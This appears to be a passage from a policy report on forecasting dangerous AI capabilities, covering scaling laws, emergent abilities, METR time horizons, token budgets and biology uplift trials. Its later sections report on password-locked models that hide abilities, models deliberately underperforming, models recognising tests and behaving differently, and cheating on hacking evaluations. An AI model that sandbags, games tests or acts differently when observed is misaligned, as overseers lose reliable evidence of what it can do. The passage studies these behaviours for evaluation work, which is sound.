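Pretraining loss, the measure of text prediction behind OpenAI's proposed limit, falls steadily as developers add data, computing power and parameters (weights). Researchers call this pattern a scaling law. It is usually close to a power law, so each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the loss by about the same percentage. If the reduction were 10 per cent, a loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.70, then 2.43, then 2.19. Such curves have held over a range of more than ten million to one, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022).

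A developer can therefore estimate the loss of a very large model from much smaller ones before paying to train it. This is of limited help to a government, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and nobody can tell from it whether a model with a loss of 2.19 could plan a cyberattack that a model with a loss of 2.43 could not. Zhilin Zhao's survey of deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), also notes that a scaling law may summarise what researchers observe without fully explaining its cause. Without an explanation, a forecaster cannot say where the curve might bend.

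### Emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which scores did not follow the smooth curve of the loss. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They took published results from five families of language models and plotted scores against the computation used in training. Each prompt contained a few solved examples and then a new question. On eight tasks, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and much better than chance above it.

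| Task | Model family | Training computation at which the ability appeared (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2 × 10^22 |
| The same arithmetic | LaMDA | 10^23 |
| MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla | 3 to 5 × 10^23 |
| TruthfulQA, questions chosen to catch out GPT-3 | Gopher | 5 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 |

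*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites accuracy on three-digit addition of 1 per cent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent for one with 13 billion and 80 per cent for one with 175 billion.

Experts can easily misread why a model fails a test. When GPT-3 did no better than chance on the Word in Context test, its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and about eight times the computation. Scale can also determine whether a technique works. Prompting models to write out their reasoning improved their answers only when the models had been trained with more than about 10^23 operations, so a technique that doesn't help this year's model may help next year's.

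Wei and colleagues did not think these thresholds were fixed. Better training data could lower them, and other researchers soon taught smaller models to follow instructions, an ability that had seemed to require a large model. Wei and colleagues also suspected that some of the jumps came from how the tasks were scored. On six of the tasks, the models' loss was already improving while their scores were still near chance.

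### The dispute over metrics

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) developed this suspicion into a general explanation. They examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that two scoring methods accounted for over 92 per cent of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent. One method gives credit only for an exactly correct answer and the other only when the model ranks the correct option first, so under either a model can improve a great deal without its score rising.

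They then tested the explanation by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The ability appeared suddenly when they marked each answer right or wrong, but improved smoothly with model size when they counted how many digits of the same answers were wrong. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest model did slightly better than chance, which a short test had been too coarse to detect. Finally, they scored image models more harshly and made them appear to gain abilities suddenly, which nobody had reported before.

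Gaps between model sizes can also make gradual improvement look like a jump. The four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could use had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest.

### A task with thirty steps

Simple arithmetic can reproduce the effect. Suppose a task has several steps, each with the same chance of success. Mistakes occur independently, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing the task is then the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power of the number of steps.

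| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing 5 steps | Chance of completing 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 74% |

Between the second row and the last, accuracy on each step rises from 90 to 99 per cent, while success on the 30-step task rises from 4 to 74 per cent. Testers who grade every step can anticipate this, because when accuracy is 90 per cent they can already calculate the task success rate at 95 and 99 per cent. Testers who record only complete successes have much less evidence. If they run the task 100 times with a model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, there is an 88 per cent chance that they will see no successes.

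But people assessing danger often have good reason to count only complete successes. An intruder who fails at the last step gets no data, and a pathogen that doesn't grow infects nobody. Here the all-or-nothing score measures the harm correctly, and the harm does become possible rather suddenly. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about measures that matter for policy. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore give a government reason to think it could forecast some jumps, if someone has worked out the steps and tested them separately, but they do not show that a jump in real danger is an illusion.

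Real tasks differ from this model, partly because attackers can often try again. If an attack succeeds 4 per cent of the time and is easy to repeat, 50 independent attempts give an 87 per cent chance of at least one success, so an AI system used for hacking may be dangerous while its test scores still look poor. Repetition helps much less when each attempt takes weeks in a laboratory. An AI system can also check its own work. If it gets each step right 90 per cent of the time and then learns to catch and correct half its mistakes, its accuracy on each step rises to 95 per cent and its success on the whole task rises from 4 to 21 per cent.

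### Jumps that remain under other metrics

Some jumps appear even when answers are scored on a continuous scale. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested copies of models saved at different points in training on the exams MMLU and C-Eval. It marked answers right or wrong and also used two continuous scores, one of which was the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. On all three measures, performance improved sharply only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain value. Snell and colleagues also found a jump under a continuous score on MMLU and on a test of common sense.

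These results give some support to Pachocki's advice to expect new abilities at particular values of the loss, but they don't provide a way to predict those values.

In at least one case, the threshold is a mathematical fact. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the usual design for language models, cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. A smoother metric would not remove that threshold. However, the problem is artificial, and the result is little evidence of how common such problems are in practice.

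Chance also affects whether a capability seems to appear suddenly. Developers usually train a frontier model only once because of the expense, so Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used small models that they could train hundreds of times in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. Models of the same size differed only in the random numbers that set their starting point and the order of their training data. The models practised addition with numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes they fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle the longer numbers and one that had not. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually. A researcher who trained only one model of each size might see a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the random numbers.

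Zhao, Qin and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5, a family of published language models. They replaced part of a model with random weights and retrained 80 copies on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most copies could not answer in the right format. At 10 per cent the copies split into two groups, and above 20 per cent all of them answered in the right format. A model three times the size did so consistently at 10 per cent. The split remained when the copies were scored on a continuous scale, which Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation would not predict.

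If dangerous skills behave this way, some training runs may produce them at model sizes well below those at which most runs do. One company's model could fail a test for a skill while a rival's model of the same size passed it. However, these experiments used small models and harmless skills, and nobody can afford to repeat them hundreds of times with frontier models.

A sudden change can also occur during training without showing up in the loss. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. Vocabulary statistics showed an abrupt shift from fragments to real words that was not visible in the loss curve. A result from such a small model is weak evidence about frontier systems, but it is a reason to test abilities directly during training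 rather than rely on the loss.

### Predicting an ability before it appears

Barnett and Thiergart objected to triggers because nobody can predict how far a precursor is from the danger. Snell and colleagues offer a partial answer. They fine-tune a model that still fails at a task, which means training it further on examples of that task. Fine-tuned models gain the ability at an earlier stage than ordinary ones, and with more examples they gain it earlier still. Snell and colleagues vary the number of examples and extrapolate back to almost none to estimate when a model will gain the ability without fine-tuning.

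They tested the method on abilities that had already appeared. Using only saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model that scored at or near chance, they predicted when models with 7 and 13 billion parameters would improve. The table shows how far ahead the method worked.

| Test | How far ahead, in training computation |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
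| CoLA, judging grammar | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday reasoning | 1.9 times |

Once models have begun to succeed at a task, their performance on it is much easier to predict. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI used such models to predict the performance of one trained with 1,000 times as much compute. Abilities that no model has yet shown are hard to predict, and they matter most to a government waiting for a first sign of danger.

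How much notice a prediction gives depends on how quickly developers increase training computation. If they quadrupled it every year, a prediction about models trained with four times the current amount would give a year's notice, and one about models trained with twice the current amount would give six months. A year might be enough to finish a law already in draft, but six months probably would not be enough to write a new one.

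The method also requires knowing which ability to look for and having a few hundred examples of it. For a biological weapon, collecting the examples could itself be dangerous. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning on one task may work less well for AI agents that have to combine many skills, as an attacker's agent probably would. They also tried the method on harder programming problems, which even the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, almost always failed. They predicted success at about 325 billion parameters, but had no model of that size to test the prediction.

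Another approach is to predict scores on a task directly from the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39 per cent) followed a smooth, predictable curve. On the other 28, scores jumped, fell as models improved, rose and fell, varied erratically or showed no trend.

Small changes to an experiment could also alter the result. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found clearly different trends in three of them. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of possible answers to each question. In another comparison, which of two sets of training data looked better depended on whether the researchers measured the loss on web text or computer code.

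Most of the irregular patterns were not jumps, so the 61 per cent figure is not the share of abilities that appear suddenly. Lourie and colleagues also think better methods may make prediction more reliable. For now, a forecaster needs evidence that a particular ability scales smoothly before relying on a curve to predict it, and there may be no such evidence for a dangerous ability that no model yet has.

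### METR's time horizons

Progress looks much smoother when measured across many tasks at once. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first measures or estimates how long a human expert needs for each of more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a human expert would need, and models usually finish much faster.

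In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The pace might have quickened to a doubling every four months in 2024 (METR, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, 2025). In January 2026, METR enlarged its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend (METR, 2026).

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year at the new rate |
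|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Changing the tasks made the recent trend steeper, because it lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. On the new tasks, early versions of GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, Claude Sonnet 3.7 an hour, and Claude Opus 4.5 more than five hours. The estimate for Opus 4.5 was very uncertain, ranging from under three hours to about twelve.

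By May 2026 the best models could do so many of METR's test tasks that METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. On 20 November it published a new version of the test with much longer tasks, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete work that takes a person about a week, and the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. A forum post about the January figures, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, had predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027. Doubling every 3.6 months is still growth of about ten times a year, so the slowdown had not come by November.

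Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. One reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. This is only partly reassuring, because it is easy to check whether a program has broken into a computer, so hacking skill may well follow the faster trend.

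### How far to trust the trend

The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long human experts needed for the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, an error that large would make the estimated date on which models reach a given horizon about four months too early or too late.

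In March 2026, METR fixed a statistical mistake and lowered its time-horizon estimates for some recent models by up to 20 per cent.

The time a task takes people also doesn't track its difficulty for AI evenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025, which may explain part of the apparent acceleration. It cannot explain all of it, because the horizon then grew more than fivefold in the nine months between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.5, on tasks where further gains are harder.

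The Epoch Capabilities Index measures progress by combining many benchmark results into one scale. Epoch AI, which compiles it, found in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. A five-point gain would have taken a little over four months at the earlier rate. Within days, Epoch found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched that score, and METR had already estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. Both findings make it less likely that the first result above the trend was an accident.

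### What an average can hide

An index can rise smoothly even if the abilities it measures appear suddenly, so someone watching only the index would miss the jumps. Suppose an index averages scores on 100 skills, and models go from complete failure to complete success on each skill overnight. If they gain two skills a month, the average rises by two points a month, in almost a straight line. Zhao's survey of theory covers a model of this kind, called "skill quantization".

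METR's data show some of this unevenness. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, meaning it succeeded about half the time overall on tasks of about that length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A model with a general horizon of a week could therefore have a much longer or shorter one for hacking or laboratory biology.

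One weak skill can also keep a model from completing a dangerous task. Suppose an attack has 30 steps, and a model succeeds 99 per cent of the time at 29 of them but only 2 per cent of the time at the other. It completes the attack 1.5 per cent of the time. If a new model succeeds at the difficult step 90 per cent of the time and is no better at anything else, it completes the attack 67 per cent of the time. The average success rate per step has risen only from 96 to 99 per cent. To get advance warning, testers would have to know which step was holding the model back and measure it separately.

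### How a steeper trend shortens the warning

Even without any jump, faster growth leaves less time to respond. If a general-purpose model becomes dangerous when its horizon reaches some multiple of the current one, the time remaining is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed. For example, if models can now do a week's work, the time left is two doubling times if the danger begins at four weeks, or four if it begins at sixteen.

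| Doubling time | Time until a four-week horizon | Time until a sixteen-week horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 3.6 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| 1.8 months | 4 months | 7 months |

If models' time horizon doubled every seven months, a government that needs a year to pass a law could wait until the horizon reached one week and still finish before it reached four weeks. At the current pace, the law would come too late. If AI research then doubled the pace again, a year would be too long even for the more distant threshold.

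Recent progress suggests that forecasts based on past trends can be off by more than a year. In February 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. A forecast using the seven-month doubling time that METR published the following month would have put a 40-hour horizon in about March 2028. Models reached roughly that level by November 2026, about 16 months sooner. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in the meantime, but many governments would need that long to pass a law.

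The faster four-month doubling time, which METR raised as a possibility in 2025, would have predicted the date almost to the month. But at the time it was based on only about a year of data, compared with six years for the slower figure. Forecasters need several new models to confirm that a trend has steepened, and some of the warning time passes while they wait for those models.

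## Whether tests show what a model can do

Forecasters extrapolate from test scores, so their trends are only as reliable as the tests. A score is a lower bound on ability, because a model that completes a task without cheating can certainly do it, while one that fails might have succeeded with more help (the elicitation gap).

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish two common meanings of "capability". A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to the tester's prompts. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would produce good answers, whether or not anyone has found that prompt. In a test of translation from French, a tester could reasonably ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but not paste in a French-English dictionary, because the prompt would then supply the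 ability. Testing cannot prove that a model lacks a capability, because nobody can try every reasonable prompt.

Scores can also be low for more ordinary reasons. In October 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until that year, warned that software bugs sometimes get in a model's way during a test. It added that researchers cannot tell from a pass rate how many more tasks the model would solve if engineers improved its tools and prompts. AISI increasingly reads records of what models did during tests, as well as counting passes.

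### What additions to a finished model are worth

Much of the elicitation gap comes from improvements that engineers can make after training. They can write better prompts, connect the model to tools, put it inside agent software that splits a job into steps, have it produce many answers and pick the best, or train it further on a narrow task. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares such improvements by estimating how much extra training computation would give the same benefit. If a model with a calculator scores as well as a plain model trained with five times the computation, the calculator is equivalent to a fivefold increase in training computation on that test.

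The scores came from other researchers' papers. Most of the additions were worth more than a factor of 5, and some more than 20.

| Addition | Test | Equivalent increase in training computation | One-off cost, as a share of training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Language understanding | More than 26 times | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
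| A request to think step by step | Many tests | More than 9 times | None | 10 times higher |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Facts, mathematics and dates | More than 20 times | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Agent software | Programming | More than 10 times | None | About 80 times higher |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Mathematics | More than 26 times | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |

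Davidson and colleagues had confidence in the general picture but little in any single figure. They also could not tell how much a model would gain from several additions at once. The gains are narrower than those from a larger training run, since giving a model a calculator, for example, does not improve its French.

Fine-tuning a model typically costs less than 1 per cent as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so fine-tuning a model of that size would typically cost under $500,000, and sometimes under $5,000. Many more people can afford that than can afford to train a frontier model, so a model may become more dangerous after official testing has finished. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a "safety buffer" like the one Karnofsky recommends before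 a tripwire.

Some of these additions are now standard. Developers train models to reason step by step and to use tools, so testers no longer have to remember to ask for either. The best-documented gap in 2026 between test results and what a model can do comes from how much work testers let the model do before they stop it.

### The token budget

An AI agent reads and writes tokens at every step of a task, including planning, checking its work and recovering from mistakes. Testers have to limit how many tokens it can use, and AISI's work shows that test results depend heavily on that limit.

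AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimated models' time horizons for hacking tasks at an 80 per cent success rate, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do. It keeps the cap because it makes results comparable over time, and because without it the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. For example, GPT-5.5 failed at one of the six longest tasks under the cap but solved it on every attempt without the cap.

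AISI also runs simulations in which a model must carry out a long attack on a company's network, and there it allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many. It found that performance would probably still improve with a larger budget, especially for recent models. The 100-million-token result is therefore also a lower bound on what a model can do, though a much better one.

AISI investigated the effect more thoroughly in *More compute, more capability*, published around the start of July. Researchers raised each model's token budget in stages and recorded how its score changed, instead of scoring it once. If the score is still rising when the test stops, the model can do better than that score shows. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's short hacking tasks only when given 10 million tokens or more, and some of these tasks needed up to 50 million. On public tests of software engineering,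 raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 per cent.

A fixed token limit distorts test results most on long tasks. According to AISI, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for one that would take an hour, and billions for one that would take a week. In one of the network simulations, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a limit below 30 million tokens. A tester who set a lower limit would have recorded a failure every time and might have concluded that the models lacked the skill.

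Newer models also make better use of extra tokens than older ones, so a low cap hides some of the progress between them. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60 per cent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. At the frontier, the larger budget raised the estimated time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

A token cap in testing could delay a trigger by months. Suppose a government had agreed to restrict models once they could complete eight-hour hacking tasks, and its testers used the 2.5-million-token cap. They would measure a horizon of two hours, two doublings short of the limit. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, the trigger would go off more than nine months after models with a larger token budget had passed the limit.

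A state would use 50 million tokens on an attack even if few criminals would, and AISI expects the same ability to reach poorer users as the price of tokens falls. An attacker pays only for the task it wants done, while a testing institute has to pay for hundreds of tasks on every new model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that sharply rising computing costs were putting financial pressure on the researchers who do this testing.

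More computation doesn't always help. On a test of health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and may be weaker where feedback is missing, slow or unreliable. If so, the token budget probably matters less for laboratory biology than for hacking, since an experiment may take days to show whether the advice was good.

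A plateau makes a low score more believable. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which more resources don't help a model complete harder tasks, and to predict the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones. METR (2026) similarly holds that if a score keeps rising with the budget, a measure of ability has to take the budget into account. A legal threshold such as "can complete an eight-hour attack" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the budget.

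### Whether further training uncovers hidden ability

Extra tokens may not help if a model has an ability that it doesn't use when asked. Greenblatt and colleagues wanted to know whether fine-tuning would bring out such an ability. Natural examples are scarce, and testers who fail to find a hidden ability can't tell whether it was there, so the researchers built models with hidden abilities.

The researchers trained a fairly strong model to answer as well as it could when a prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the answers of a much weaker model. For programming problems, the strong model had 7 billion parameters and the weak one 1 billion. A tester who did not know the password would think the model was bad at programming. The researchers then fine-tuned the model without using the password, as such a tester would have to. Since they knew how well it did with the password,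 they could measure how much of the hidden ability they had recovered.

Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks that require a long answer, such as writing a program or solving a mathematics problem. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one subject also unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

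The method was less reliable when the demonstrations came from a mediocre model. The locked model improved but often stayed well below its real ability, however many demonstrations it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this weakened the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which had used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to mark answers right or wrong. It recovered most of the programming ability but did worse in mathematics, because the locked model rarely produced a correct answer for the training to reward.

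This limitation is more serious now than it was in 2024. Fine-tuning a model on good demonstrations requires people who can produce them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on tests of more than 30 models, found in December 2025 that AI was becoming competitive with or better than human experts in a growing number of fields. In those fields, testers have to rely more on scoring the model's own attempts. This works better for hacking and programming, where a computer can do the scoring, than for biology.

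A password is also an unusually simple lock on a model's abilities. Models that had learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned it afterwards. An ability that a model hides for some other reason might be harder still to find. The experiments did not cover a developer who deliberately makes a model resistant to testing, as Volkswagen once concealed its cars' emissions. More recently, AISI evaluated ten methods for detecting models that underperform on purpose, using a game in which auditors try to identify them. AISI has also published a protocol for elicitation experiments, so that testers can compare how hard they tried to draw out a model's abilities.

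How hard testers should try to draw out a model's capabilities depends on what access people will have to it. A customer who can only send prompts cannot fine-tune the model, so testers may reasonably concentrate on prompts, tools and token budgets. Anyone who downloads or steals the weights can train the model further. Some developers try to prevent misuse by removing dangerous material from the training data. In October 2026, AISI found that this worked for open models that work with proteins, but that fine-tuning might undo it. A test that omits further training can therefore make an open model look safer than it is.

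### Models that suspect a test

Models can underperform on purpose, and they often suspect they are being tested. In one test from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of cases, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure for Mythos Preview was about 29 per cent, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, but it came from Anthropic's own tests, so the two figures do not show how fast the suspicion has grown. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months.

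Disguising a test is difficult. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment that placed an AI agent in a closed environment, with some precautions to keep the agent from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2 with tools that examine a model's internal workings, and found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post that reports these figures, criticises Anthropic for saying little or nothing about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. Without that information, readers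 cannot tell which way to correct the test results, or by how much.

Two recent experiments found different effects from telling a model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding a line to the prompt that described the task as part of a test of behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but its predecessor's only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days, and its author calls the result very tentative. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), by two OpenAI researchers, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it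 what the test was for, correctly or incorrectly, changed the results a great deal.

These experiments measured how models behave rather than what they can do. A model might cheat less when observed and still get full marks on a hacking test. The worry with capability tests is that a model might recognise a test of dangerous skills and do less than its best. Greenblatt and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning would often expose this if testers have good demonstrations and permission to train the model.

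### Tests that overstate danger

Scores can also be too high. One cause is cheating, since a model may get the marks without doing the task. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Cheating on a hacking test takes some hacking skill, but perhaps not the skill the test was meant to measure. The test may also be easier than a real attack. As of May, AISI's network simulations had no active defenders, and the model began with access to the network. AISI cautions that success in them doesn't show how a model would do against a well-defended company.

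The gap between test results and real-world performance is larger in biology. Models outperform experts on written tests about laboratory procedures and troubleshooting, but these tests don't measure whether models help beginners do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of its kind to test this.

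The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

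The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce this difference. AI users did better at growing cells (69 per cent succeeded, against 55 per cent), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also generally got somewhat further through the procedures. The researchers tracked 22 steps, and 21 of them were completed by a larger share of the people with AI than of those without it.

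The models' knowledge did not transfer well to beginners. The models frequently gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that are hard for a novice to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, the people using AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

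The trial by Hong and colleagues is good evidence that a high score on a written test does not prove a model can turn a novice into a weapon maker. It is weaker evidence that the models gave no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

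The trial also has an elicitation gap. Forty per cent of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work, although the models could read images. More practised users might have got more help from the same models, and specialised biology software has since reduced some of the errors that held the novices back. But real weapon makers would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial did for its participants. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The models they tested were also well over a year old by December 2026.

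### Biology safeguards without proof of danger

The companies that added biology safeguards to new models in 2025 were responding to this kind of uncertainty. They had once been able to rule out the danger because models scored poorly on written tests, but by 2025 models were beating experts on those tests, and nobody had shown whether a novice could succeed with a model's help. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 for this reason, before the novices had started work in the laboratory.

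The trial would not have settled the matter even if the results had been ready. Suppose a company had decided to add safeguards if at least 10 per cent of novices could complete the core tasks with a model's help. About 5 per cent of the 77 people in the group did so, but that result is consistent with a true rate of about 11 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To rule out a rate above its threshold, the company would have needed a larger trial, repeated for each new generation of models.

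Whether to act in this situation depends on how much of a burden the safeguards impose. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes filters on the public model, Claude Fable 5, that pass the user to an older model when they detect any of three subjects, including biology. This is a nuisance for biologists with legitimate questions, but everyone else keeps the better model. Such a minor inconvenience is easy to justify on inconclusive evidence. A ban on releasing the model would be much harder to justify, and a supporter of waiting could fairly cite Hong and colleagues' trial, in which a feared danger turned out smaller than the written tests implied.

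Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns help with known weapons, and the higher one concerns novel weapons. Anthropic was already treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold in September 2026, according to the model's system card. In November, it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that verdict but disputed how much protection the tests offer, because he doubted they would catch a sudden large increase in ability in advance.

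His doubt is reasonable. Testers can check a model's advice about a known weapon against what experts already know. For a novel weapon, they have no correct answers to check against and no expert demonstrations for fine-tuning, and fine-tuning recovered hidden ability least reliably when good demonstrations were missing. A model's failure on a test about novel weapons is therefore weaker evidence of safety than its failure on a test about known ones, even though the harm the test is meant to rule out could be greater.

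## How late test results arrive and how soon rivals catch up

Even an accurate test result can reach a government too late. Officials who want to contain a dangerous capability by restricting the few companies that have it must act after they learn of it and before an unrestricted developer can offer the same thing. Slow testing and reporting shorten this period, as do competitors that catch up quickly. Competitors that publish their model weights matter most, because nobody can recall the copies.

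### Tests that models outgrow

Models may improve faster than people can build tests for them. The best models had outgrown METR's tasks by May 2026, and METR did not publish longer ones until 20 November. For about six months, people who followed METR's time horizons could not tell how far the strongest models' horizons exceeded 16 hours.

A test saturates when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish good models from better ones. When Phan and colleagues introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, in January 2025, the best model scored 8 per cent. In November 2026, 22 months later, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. That model could use tools, which may explain part of the increase, but the exam is approaching saturation.

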